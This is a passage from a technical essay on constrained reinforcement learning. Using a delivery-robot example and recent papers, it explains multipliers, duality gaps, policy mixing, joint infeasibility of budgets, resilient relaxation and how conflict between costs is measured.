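| 1.875 | 1.375 | −7.75 | −7.75 | −7.75 | 5.25 |

The dual problem is to find the weights with the lowest bound. This is much easier than searching through policies, because the bound is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Where one policy is best, the slope of the bound in the direction of λ_k is d_k minus that policy's cost for harm k. The usual training method, which raises a weight while its cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise, therefore moves the weights in a direction that lowers the bound.

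*Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each excess by a fixed scale for that cost, which makes the updates less sensitive to units. If both the cost and its scale switch from minutes to seconds, the same step size acts 60 times as strongly, rather than 3,600 times as it would without the division.

### When the lowest bound is exact

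The lowest bound for the robot, 5.25, equals the best reward it can earn. In general the two may differ, by an amount called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero in a CMDP if the reward and costs at each step are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every budget (Slater's condition).

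The result is not obvious, because changing what a system does in one state changes how often it reaches the others, so rewards do not depend on the policy in any simple way. The proof avoids this problem by mixing policies. For any two sets of budgets, there is a policy whose reward and amount of each harm are exactly midway between those of the two best policies. That policy stays within the average budgets, so the best reward for those budgets is at least the average of the two best rewards. With a blocked-minute budget of 4, for example, the robot can earn 5.25 with a near-miss budget of 4 and 10 with a near-miss budget of 8. A half-and-half mixture of those policies earns 7.625 with 6 near misses or fewer, and the best policy for a budget of 6 earns 9. A graph of the best reward against the budgets therefore never curves upwards. At any point on the graph, a flat sheet can touch it from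 above without cutting through it, and the slopes of the sheet are the multipliers.

This theorem covers every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues proved that, for a network, the loss is at most its approximation error multiplied by a factor that grows with the multipliers and with how far ahead the system looks. They tested this on a simulated system that could cross a river by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap vanished when they found the exact best policy for each multiplier, and grew when they forced the system to treat larger areas as a single state. They concede that most networks in use represent only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a distribution of actions, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

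The gap can also reappear when designers are unsure how the world works and require the budgets to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that closes when the uncertainty disappears.

### Why the right weights do not pick the right mixture

Paternain and colleagues conclude that budgets and weights produce the same set of trade-offs. This is true of the best achievable rewards and costs, but the equivalence does not extend to finding a policy, which a designer also needs.

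At the exact multipliers, all three of the robot's routes score −7.75, and so does every mixture of them. Sending every parcel by Fast therefore scores the same as the correct mixture, even though it causes twice the permitted near misses. Changing the weights slightly makes a single route score best. The robot always takes Fast with weights of 1.7 and 1.4, Slow with 2.0 and 1.2, and Detour with 2.0 and 1.5. Calculating the weights to more decimal places would not help, because no weights make the correct mixture of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 the only best choice.

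The update rule never settles on the mixture either, but it produces the right proportions over time. Suppose the multipliers start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the robot makes 100 deliveries per round by whichever route is best at the current weights. For the first 17 rounds it uses only Fast and Slow. From round 18 it repeats the same four rounds forever:

| Round | Near-miss weight | Blocked-minute weight | Route | Near misses over budget | Blocked minutes over budget |
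|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Detour | −1 | −1 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 1.7 | Fast | 4 | −2 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.5 | Detour | −1 | −1 |
| 21 | 2.2 | 1.4 | Slow | −2 | 4 |

Over each cycle the robot takes Fast once, Slow once and Detour twice, and the excesses cancel out. If the designers stopped training and kept the latest weights, the robot would always take the same route. Averaging the weights over the cycle would not help either, because at the averages, 2.1 and 1.6, the robot always takes Detour.

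### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a simple patrol task. A system moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the system spends a third of its time in each place.

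No fixed weights single out the required behaviour. Suppose the system earns 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ points for each step at the first site and λ₂ for each step at the second. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If the larger weight is above 1, the system stays at the site with that weight forever. If both equal 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal, including those that never visit one of the sites.

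Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input along with the state, so it learns how to act at any weights. In use, the system regularly compares the time spent at each site with the requirement and updates the multipliers. Each multiplier therefore tracks how far the system has fallen behind at its site, and when the shortfall grows large enough, the system goes there.

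They prove that a system run this way meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds all the requirements, that rewards are bounded and that the measurements are unbiased. In a larger simulation with four sites, which needed 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

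Ordinary training also switches between policies, but more slowly, because the system must relearn its behaviour each time. In the two-site task, one multiplier passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds of ten steps, but the policy changed only after about 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between. A policy that already has a behaviour for every weight can switch immediately. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to groups of systems that each keep their own copy of the multipliers and exchange information to keep the copies close.

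The guarantee applies only to long-run averages. A delivery robot with moving multipliers would still spend whole rounds on Fast, with 8 near misses in each of those rounds. Its choice of route would also depend on its recent record, which might be harder to explain to residents than a fixed rota.

### Szepesvári and the reward hypothesis

These examples bear on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single summed reward can express all goals. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári argues that using the optimal multipliers to combine the reward and every cost into a single reward can produce a policy that is wrong for the original constrained problem. The single-reward problem always has a best policy that never randomises, but the constrained problem may have no such policy.

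He traces the mistake to ties and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice can expect to break even whatever she does, so Bob's strategy gives her no reason to randomise. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so she has to pick each move with equal probability to leave him nothing to exploit. Similarly, the solution of a constrained problem has to be a policy that remains best even if the multipliers can change in response to it. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints.

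Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a stronger conclusion by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. They require this because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. They prove that only a weighted sum of the original rewards could produce such a ranking, and that a weighted sum cannot reproduce the ranking of a constrained problem except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

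The robot example shows why. With a near-miss budget of 5 and no other limit, moving parcels from Slow to Fast improves the policy until half of them go by Fast. Moving any more exceeds the budget and makes the policy unacceptable. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate as parcels move, so it cannot rise and then fall.

### The case for mixing

One can reply to Szepesvári that weights fail only at ties, and that a designer who knows about a tie can resolve it by mixing the tied policies. The optimal multipliers narrow the search to those policies, and the budgets then determine the proportions of the mix, as the three equations did for the robot. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) does this for planning problems. Its algorithm finds the optimal multipliers, keeps every policy that ties for best, and extracts the best randomized policy from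 them with little extra computation.

Mixing answers the practical objection, but the theoretical one partly holds, because the designer has to use the budgets again to work out the mixture, which can't be done from the two weights alone. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) similarly shows that no fixed reward can express constrained problems in general, but that a reward that keeps changing in response to the policy can solve them. Mixing also helps only to find the best policy, so Skalse and Abate's objection about ranking all the others still stands.

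How the system mixes policies also matters. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that in its problem the system can draw one policy at random at the start and follow it from then on. The limits are then met on average over the possible draws. But if the town drew the robot's route once a year, it would have a one in four chance of using Fast for the whole year. A rota that changes the route from parcel to parcel avoids this risk.

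In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about averaging all the policies from a training run, which also requires storing them all. They instead remove the ties by adding a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Each set of weights then has exactly one best policy, usually one that chooses at random. They prove that training can reach a single policy within ε of the best reward and of every budget, and that the number of updates needed grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates.

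With an entropy bonus, the robot's best share of each route is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is the size of the bonus. If τ is 0.1, weights of about 1.892 and 1.392 produce 1/4 Fast, 1/4 Slow and 1/2 Detour. Fixed weights can now produce the right mixture, but only if they are very accurate. Raising the near-miss weight by just 0.05 cuts Fast from 25 per cent of parcels to about 2 per cent, and blocked minutes rise to 5.2, well over the budget. A larger bonus makes the mixture less sensitive to the weights, but in most problems it also adds more randomness than the task needs.

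### If the system may not randomise

Some operators may need a fixed policy, perhaps because they must justify each decision. If the robot must send every parcel by the same route, only Detour meets budgets of 4 and 4, and the reward falls from 5.25 to 2. The lowest upper bound is still 5.25, so the duality gap is now 3.25.

There may then be no weights that select the best policy. Suppose the robot gets a fourth route, through the park, with a reward of 5 and with 4 near misses and 4 blocked minutes. It would be the best single route within the budgets. But the mixture of the other three averages the same number of near misses and blocked minutes and earns 0.25 more reward, so at any weights at least one of those three scores higher than the park, and the robot never chooses the park. With budgets, the designer could find the park route by checking the four routes one at a time.

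Real systems have far too many fixed policies to check this way. Szepesvári explains that even deciding whether any of them meets the budgets is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Such a method could also be used to quickly find a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once.

This matters less in two cases. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap is zero even for fixed policies if states vary continuously and, roughly speaking, no single state has a positive probability. The policy can then use tiny differences between states in place of a coin toss. For example, the robot could choose its route by the exact weight of the parcel.

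Randomising also doesn't help if a limit has to hold at every step instead of on average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains that every action the policy might take must then be safe on its own, so a safe action cannot make up for an unsafe one.

### From weights back to budgets

Converting weights into budgets is simpler. We find the best policy for the weights, measure how much of each harm it causes, and use those amounts as the budgets. That policy is also the best one within those budgets. If another policy stayed within them and had a higher reward, its penalties would be no higher, so its weighted sum would be higher, and the first policy would not have been the best for the weights.

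Converting weights into budgets helps anyone who has to judge another designer's weights. Readers may disagree about whether weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on the robot's harms are cautious or reckless. With these weights the robot takes Fast, so they amount to budgets of 8 near misses and 2 blocked minutes, which a resident can understand and dispute.

Many different weights imply the same budgets, and most budgets do not match any weights that avoid a tie between routes. When a single route is best, the robot's levels of the two harms can only be 8 and 2, 2 and 8, or 3 and 3. A town that adjusts the weights will see the robot jump between these three outcomes and may conclude that nothing in between is possible.

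### Calibrating one weight in a language model

The conversion works much more smoothly in a system with many similar options. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit harmful answers from a language model without retraining the model. In the main version of the method, LARA, the model writes 20 answers to each prompt. One scoring model rates their helpfulness r and another their harmfulness c, and the system returns the answer with the highest r − λc.

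To find λ, the researchers collected 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. Their Lagrangian includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, which plays the same role as an entropy bonus. Each λ therefore has a single best policy, and its expected harm falls smoothly as λ rises, so binary search can find the weight by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range to be cautious.

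The table gives their results for a version of Meta's Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Harm scores are on an arbitrary scale, and lower means less harmful.

| Harm budget | Weight λ | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | Cannot be met | |

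With no penalty the system scores −3.503, so a budget of −3 has a weight of zero, as complementary slackness requires. Each further tightening of the budget by 0.25 requires a larger increase in the weight than the last, and the final step to −4.5 multiplies the weight by ten. A designer choosing a weight by hand would have little reason to guess that weights of 1.7 and 17 lead to such similar measured harm.

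These figures show that the calibration controls the harm score, but they don't establish that it controls harm. When the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the answers, its ratings were nearly the same with no penalty, the calibrated weight and a much larger weight. They attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models in their main evaluation. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have changed the scores more than it changed the answers. Retraining the model under a harm limit gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in both evaluations.

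LARA also has only one budget. With several, the upper bound would still be a convex function of the weights, and the penalty for leaving the original behaviour would still prevent ties, so a search should work in principle. But binary search finds one weight at a time, and adjusting one weight can push another harm back over its budget. A sudden rise in the weights would also be harder to interpret, since it might come from one budget that is too strict or from a combination of budgets. Chittepu and colleagues did not test LARA with several budgets.

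*Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets two budgets for a model that answers questions about images. One limits harmful help and the other limits refusals of harmless requests, so the model cannot meet both by refusing everything. Each budget has its own multiplier, which acts as its penalty weight and changes after every training step. The method finds these weights while retraining the model, so it does not show whether a designer could calibrate two weights for a finished model.

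## Checking whether all the budgets can be met together

Designers can convert budgets into weights only if some policy meets all the budgets. Suppose the town allows at most 2.5 near misses and 2.5 blocked minutes per 100 deliveries. Slow causes only 2 near misses and Fast causes only 2 blocked minutes, so the robot can meet either budget alone. But near misses and blocked minutes add up to 10 for Fast, 10 for Slow and 6 for Detour. Every mixture of these routes therefore has a total of at least 6, while the two budgets together allow only 5. No policy can meet both budgets, so they are jointly infeasible.

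### Proving that no policy exists

The same argument works for any number of harms. Choose a weight w_k for each harm, none of them negative, and find the policy with the lowest weighted cost. If

min_π Σ w_k J_Ck(π) > Σ w_k d_k

then no policy meets all the budgets, because a policy that did would have a weighted cost of at most Σ w_k d_k. These weights need not reflect how bad the harms are, and the reward plays no part.

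Badly chosen weights may prove nothing. Budgets of 2.5 near misses and 4 blocked minutes allow a total of 6.5, which is more than Detour's 6, so equal weights reveal no problem. With a weight of 5 on near misses and 1 on blocked minutes, however, Fast costs 42 and the other two routes cost 18 each, while the budgets allow only 16.5. For the robot, four conditions settle every case. It can meet its budgets exactly when

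d_1 ≥ 2, d_2 ≥ 2, 5d_1 + d_2 ≥ 18 and d_1 + 5d_2 ≥ 18

If a system may mix its policies and the budgets can't all be met together, some set of weights will always prove it. Mixing makes the achievable combinations of harm form a convex region, so a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two harms) can separate that region from any budgets that can't be met. This may fail if the robot must send every parcel the same way. No single route meets budgets of 2.5 and 5.5, but no weights can prove it, because a mixture of half Slow and half Detour would meet them exactly.

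Joint infeasibility can also make the search for multipliers fail. With budgets of 2.5 and 2.5 and the same weight λ on both harms, the upper bound on the reward is 2 − λ when λ is greater than 2. Raising λ lowers this bound without limit, so no multipliers give a lowest bound.

### Testing a small, known problem

If designers know all the costs, a computer can answer the question with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. For the robot, the program finds the smallest number t that makes these limits achievable, where no share may be negative:

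8F + 2S + 3D ≤ 2.5 + t

2F + 8S + 3D ≤ 2.5 + t

F + S + D = 1

The answer is t = 0.5, with every parcel going by Detour. A positive t means the budgets cannot all be met together. If t is negative, its size is the safety margin. The calculation also produces a multiplier for each budget, and when t is positive, these multipliers are weights that prove the budgets cannot all be met. Here they are both 1/2.

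For a problem with many states, x(s, a) replaces the route shares. It is the share of discounted time that the system spends in state s taking action a. Costs are still weighted sums of these shares, but the shares must also be consistent with how the system moves:

Σ_a x(s′, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Here ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. There is one unknown for each pair of state and action. This is manageable for thousands of pairs, but a robot with a camera has far too many.

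Randomness alone can make a budget impossible to meet. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) ran a linear program on a small grid world in which the system sometimes moved in the wrong direction. When this happened often enough, the program had no solution, even with only one budget.

### When the model is unknown

Linear programming requires a fully known model. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use a series of ordinary training runs instead. Each run trains the system to minimise a weighted sum of the harms. The designers then measure how much of each harm the resulting policy causes, shift weight towards the harms that are over budget, and train again.

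A mixture of all the policies from these runs gets as close to the budgets as any policy can, apart from errors in training and measurement and an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of runs. Halving this last error therefore takes four times as many runs. If the budgets can be met together, the distance to them falls towards zero. For the robot with budgets of 2.5 and 2.5, the distance would level off at about 0.71, the straight-line distance from (2.5, 2.5) to Detour's (3, 3).

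Such a test is more reliable when it finds a policy that meets the budgets than when it doesn't. Finding one proves that the budgets are feasible, apart from measurement error, regardless of how the designers found it. To prove that the budgets are infeasible, the designers must know the lowest weighted total of harms that any policy can achieve, but training gives them only the lowest found so far. If the robot never discovered Detour, its lowest total would appear to be 10, and budgets of 4 and 4 would look impossible even though the robot can meet them.

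Designers can also use a feasibility test to find the highest reward possible within the budgets. They add a minimum reward to the requirements and run the test, then raise the minimum if all the requirements can be met together and lower it if they can't. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this kind of binary search. Ten tests narrow the range of possible values by a factor of about 1,000.

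### Checking one harm at a time

Brahmanage and Kumar also propose budget-conditioned reachability, a way to enforce budgets without multipliers. For each action, they estimate the lowest expected future harm if the system takes that action and then behaves as cautiously as possible. The system may take only actions whose estimate fits within its remaining budget, and it maximises reward among them.

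With one budget, the system always has a permitted action, because if the most cautious policy fits within the remaining budget, so does that policy's next action. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the system then meets its budget on average, as long as the budget was attainable at the start. In all 38 simulated tasks tested, the system stayed within its budget on average.

To handle several budgets, the extended method makes separate estimates for each harm and permits only actions that pass every test. This can permit an action after which each budget can be met alone but not all of them together, because the tests rely on different assumptions about what the robot will do next. The near-miss test assumes that the robot will minimise near misses from then on, and the blocked-minute test assumes that it will minimise blocked minutes.

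Suppose the robot has 100 parcels to deliver, with budgets of 2.5 near misses and 2.5 blocked minutes, and that the average rates are exact, so each Slow delivery causes 0.02 near misses and 0.08 blocked minutes. Before the first parcel, all three routes pass both tests. Even Fast would use only 0.08 near misses, leaving 2.42, and delivering the other 99 parcels by Slow would use 1.98.

The robot can continue longest by taking Detour. After delivering 50 parcels that way, it has 1 near miss and 1 blocked minute left for the other 50. Slow is now the only route that passes the near-miss test, and Fast is the only one that passes the blocked-minute test, so the robot has no permitted route. The proof that a permitted action always exists covers a limit on a single harm, and this example shows that the result does not hold for two.

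Designers can reduce the problem by giving a weighted sum of the harms its own budget. A limit of 5 on near misses plus blocked minutes would reveal the conflict before the robot left the depot, because the least possible total is 6. But the sum needs suitable weights. With budgets of 2.5 and 4, a limit of 6.5 on the unweighted total would miss the conflict and again let the robot set off.

### What happens in training

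Designers who skip these checks may discover during training that the budgets can't all be met together. In that case, under the weights that prove the conflict, every policy's weighted total of harms exceeds the weighted total of the budgets by at least some fixed positive amount. With the usual update rule, the sum of the multipliers under the same weights therefore rises every round by at least that amount times the step size, so at least one multiplier grows without limit.

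With both budgets set to 2.5, a step size of 0.1 and multipliers that start at zero, the robot alternates between Fast and Slow for seven rounds. From round 8 it always takes Detour, yet both multipliers rise by 0.05 per round and are above 51 by round 1,000.

In a neural network, multipliers of this size can wreck training. Roy and colleagues required their game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this with an attainable requirement for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier kept growing, the network's estimates of future rewards and costs became very inaccurate, and the character's performance collapsed.

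They prevented the collapse by normalising the multipliers, so that these and the reward's weight add up to 1:

λ_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(a_0) + Σ_j e^(z_j))

Each z_k rises while cost k is over budget, and the constant a_0 sets the reward's starting share of the weight. In the experiment, the multipliers and the network's errors stayed bounded. An impossible requirement still cannot be met, and the reward's weight shrinks towards zero while the system keeps optimising for that requirement. With two budgets, a_0 at 0 and both values of z at 5, the reward has only 0.3 per cent of the total weight.

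But a rising multiplier doesn't prove that a budget is impossible to meet. Roy and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate a requirement that the system takes a long time to learn. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes similar growth in multipliers early in training, before a robot has learned a task that it eventually manages. To check, designers can use the latest multipliers as the weights in an infeasibility test. For the robot in round 1,000, the multipliers are nearly equal, and using nearly equal weights in the test proves that its budgets are infeasible.

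Another common precaution is to cap the multipliers. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that a cap has the same effect as letting the system exceed its limits for a fixed penalty per unit, and that it tends to concentrate the violations on a few limits. If the town capped both of the robot's multipliers at 1, the best policy would send 11 parcels in 12 by Fast and the other by Slow. It would cause exactly 2.5 blocked minutes but 7.5 near misses, three times the near-miss budget. A cap chosen to keep training stable would therefore also determine how many people the robot frightens.

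### Choosing which budgets to loosen

Once the town knows that its budgets can't all be met together, it has to loosen at least one. The smallest equal increase raises both budgets to 3, which only Detour meets. If the town instead counts each near miss over budget as ten times as bad as each extra blocked minute, the best change leaves the near-miss budget at 2.5 and raises the blocked-minute budget to 5.5. The robot then sends half its parcels by Slow and half by Detour.

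| Repair | Near misses | Blocked minutes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both budgets equally | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Count excess near misses ten times as heavily | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Put near misses first | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Put blocked minutes first | 5.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

The effect of loosening both budgets by the same amount depends on the units. If the town measures blocked pavement in seconds, its budgets are 2.5 near misses and 150 seconds. The smallest equal increase that lets it meet both is about 2.77, which more than doubles the near-miss budget to 5.27 but adds less than three seconds to the pavement budget. Raising both budgets by the same percentage avoids this problem, although it still assumes that a 20 per cent overrun is equally serious for both harms.

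The town needs only a rough estimate of the harms' relative weight. Any ratio above 5 leads to the same repair as a ratio of 10, and any ratio between 1/5 and 5 leads to budgets of 3 and 3. Residents who disagree about whether a near miss is 8 or 20 times as bad as a blocked minute can still agree on the repair. They can check whether a disagreement like this matters by calculating the repair for both figures.

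A fixed order of priority avoids ratios. The town keeps the most important budget, finds the lowest achievable level of the next harm, and continues down the list. But under this rule, no number of blocked minutes could justify exceeding the near-miss budget. If the town later tightened that budget from 2.5 to 2, blocked minutes would rise from 5.5 to 8, and the town would accept the increase without a further decision. The original budgets also need to be sensible, because an unnecessarily strict budget at the top of the list can force large increases in every harm below it.

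### Resilient constrained learning

The repairs so far ignore the reward, except as a consequence. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, instead let the system loosen its own limits during training, at a price. They borrow the term "resilient" from ecology, where it describes systems that adapt to disruption. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to CMDPs. For limits on harm, the problem becomes

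maximise J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k + u_k for every k

Here u_k is the amount by which the system loosens budget k, and h is the relaxation price, a function that the designers choose. The price is zero when no budget changes, and it rises more and more steeply as the budgets loosen. At the solution, called a resilient equilibrium, loosening any budget slightly more would add as much to the price as to the reward:

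∂h/∂u_k = λ_k

Here λ_k is the multiplier for the loosened budget. An equilibrium exists even when the original budgets are infeasible, because the system can loosen them until some policy meets them all. The theory requires only that some policy stay strictly below the loosened budgets, which is a much weaker condition than requiring one to stay strictly below the original budgets.

A common choice is h(u) = α Σ u_k², where α sets how heavily loosening is penalized. The equilibrium condition is then 2αu_k = λ_k, so each budget loosens in proportion to its multiplier. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same rule for a neural network with a separate limit for each layer, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses the same balance when fine-tuning language models. The table applies the rule to the delivery robot, starting with both budgets at 2.5.

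| Price α | Loosened near-miss budget | Loosened blocked-minute budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.38 | 3.88 | 5.78 |
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| 2 or more | 3 | 3 | 2 |

When the penalty for loosening is high, the method makes the same repair as equal loosening. When the penalty is lower, the method loosens the budgets further than necessary because the extra reward outweighs the penalty. It loosens the near-miss budget more than the other because the near-miss budget has the larger multiplier.

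Ding and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems. Their constraints require at least a certain amount of something useful, rather than at most a certain amount of harm, but the mathematics is the same. One problem had 20 states, 5 actions per state and randomly generated rules for moving between states. They used a linear program to find that no policy could score more than 5.56 on the constraint, and they set the requirement at 8, so the method had to loosen it by at least 2.44. The method loosened the requirement less as they raised α. At the lowest α they plotted, 0.03, a basic version of the training method kept oscillating, while a version designed for stability settled.

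Their second problem is the patrol task with a base and two sites, except that each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before, so a run contains 10 units of discounted time. One site had to score at least 7, at 1 point per unit of time, and the other at least 9, at 1.2 points per unit. Either requirement can be met alone, since a system that goes straight to a site and stays there spends about 9 units of time at it on average. Meeting both would take 7 + 7.5 = 14.5 units, but only 10 are available. With α at 0.1, the system loosened both requirements, one more than the other, without abandoning the sites or the base.

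The researchers then moved the task to a grid of 100 squares, with the same requirements and α at 0.08. A standard method that could not loosen the requirements produced a policy that no longer monitored the area with the reward. The resilient method divided the time between all three areas and earned more. The experiments show that the method can find the compromise implied by its penalty for loosening the requirements, even when the original requirements are impossible to meet. They do not test whether people would want that compromise, and the researchers chose the penalty themselves.

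### Why the weights come back

The more a budget limits the reward, the more resilient learning loosens it. Hounie and colleagues call it natural to relax difficult constraints more. That makes sense for some of their examples, such as how far an image classifier should ignore rotations, where nobody knows the right level beforehand. It is harder to defend for budgets on injuries or frightened pedestrians. A budget may have a large multiplier simply because harming people increases the reward, and the method would then loosen it more than a budget that protects nobody in particular.

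The method also loosens budgets that the system could have met. When both of the robot's budgets are 4 and α is 1, the method raises them to 4.94 and 4.69. Anyone who intends the budgets as firm limits should therefore first check whether they can all be met together, and use this method only if they can't. The method is also an option for anyone willing to accept some extra harm for more reward.

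Designers can keep a particular budget tighter by setting a larger penalty for loosening it, but they then have to decide how much larger. With α at 0.5, doubling the penalty for near misses alone lowers the loosened near-miss budget from 4.38 to 3.44 and leaves the blocked-minute budget at 3.88. Making the penalty proportional to the excess instead of its square brings the method even closer to a weighted sum. Hounie and colleagues show that such a penalty is equivalent to fixed penalty weights as long as no harm falls below its original budget.

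The other repairs also assign weights to the harms. Loosening every budget equally gives one unit of each harm the same weight, and ranking the harms gives each one unlimited weight over the next. Budgets let a designer put off deciding how much one harm matters compared with another, but the designer must decide when no policy meets every budget.

A weighted sum raises this question at the start, but it always produces an answer. With weights of 2 and 1.5, the robot takes Detour and causes 3 of each harm, the same result as equal loosening, and nobody has to revise the limits. This is an advantage if the service must run tomorrow and the town has no time to negotiate new ones.

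With the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.2, however, the robot takes Fast, and its 8 near misses are more than three times the 2.5 the town intended to allow. The calculation still runs without an error because that limit isn't part of it. To get a warning, the town would have to write down its intended limits and compare them with the measured harm, which means choosing budgets as well as weights.

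## Finding which harms pull against each other

The robot can meet budgets of 4 near misses and 4 blocked minutes together, but each budget still affects how low the town can set the other and how much reward the town gives up for it. Anyone choosing several budgets needs to know which harms interact like this, and whether the interaction comes from the task or from how the designers trained the system.

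### Conflicting, redundant and independent costs

The policy of a learning system usually depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient of a cost is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that cost fastest. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify pairs of costs by the angle between their gradients, using its cosine:

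sim(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (|g_i| |g_j|)

Here g_i is the gradient of cost i, |g_i| is its length, and g_i · g_j is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. Two costs are

- conflicting if sim(i, j) ≤ −σ, so that a small change that lowers one tends to raise the other
- redundant if sim(i, j) ≥ κ, so that the two rise and fall together
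- independent if −η ≤ sim(i, j) ≤ η

The designer chooses the thresholds σ, κ and η. Some pairs may get no label. For example, if κ is 0.5 and η is 0.2, a pair with a similarity of 0.3 is neither redundant nor independent.

Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep to its lane, avoid collisions and stay above a minimum speed. In the situation they illustrate, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, but lane keeping and the minimum speed conflict. They stress that this depends on the car's current policy. A different policy could have different gradients, so two constraints that conflict early in training may not conflict later.

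The delivery robot example shows how much the policy matters. Suppose the policy's parameters are one score per route, and each route's share of the parcels is proportional to e^score. The middle column of the table gives the cosine for near misses and blocked minutes under three policies.

| Current policy | Cosine of the plain gradients | Cosine in the Fisher measure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% Fast, 5% Slow, 5% Detour | −0.93 | −0.85 |
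| 25% Fast, 25% Slow, 50% Detour | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| 5% Fast, 5% Slow, 90% Detour | 0.04 | −0.43 |

The costs conflict strongly for a robot that mostly takes Fast, but the plain cosine is almost zero for one that mostly takes Detour, even though both robots have the same routes with the same harms.

The right-hand column uses the Fisher measure of angle, which judges the size of a change to the policy's parameters by how much it alters the policy's choices. Lim and Yoo (2026) use this measure in *LOCU* because, they argue, plain angles between gradients may misrepresent how costs are related, since equal changes to the parameters can have very unequal effects on behaviour. For a robot that makes one choice per parcel, the Fisher cosine is the correlation between the two harm rates, with each route weighted by its share of parcels. It still depends on the policy, but it shows a moderate conflict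 where the plain cosine shows almost none. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) measures conflict between reward and cost by comparing the changes in action that would improve each.

All these measures describe small changes from the current policy, and none accounts for the budgets. Two costs can conflict strongly while both are far below their limits, and then the conflict doesn't affect the reward.

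### How one budget changes the price of another harm

We can see how the budgets interact by calculating the best policy for different pairs of them. If the town allows 4 blocked minutes, the lowest near-miss budget the robot can meet is 2.8, using Slow for a fifth of the parcels and Detour for the rest. If the town allows 8 blocked minutes, the robot can use Slow for every parcel and cause only 2 near misses. Between these points, each extra blocked minute lets the robot cause 0.2 fewer near misses.

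The budgets also interact even when they are far inside these limits. The next table keeps the near-miss budget at 4 and loosens the budget for blocked minutes. The last two columns give the multipliers, expressed as the marginal gain from loosening each budget.

| Blocked-minute budget | Fast | Slow | Detour | Reward | Price of a near miss | Price of a blocked minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
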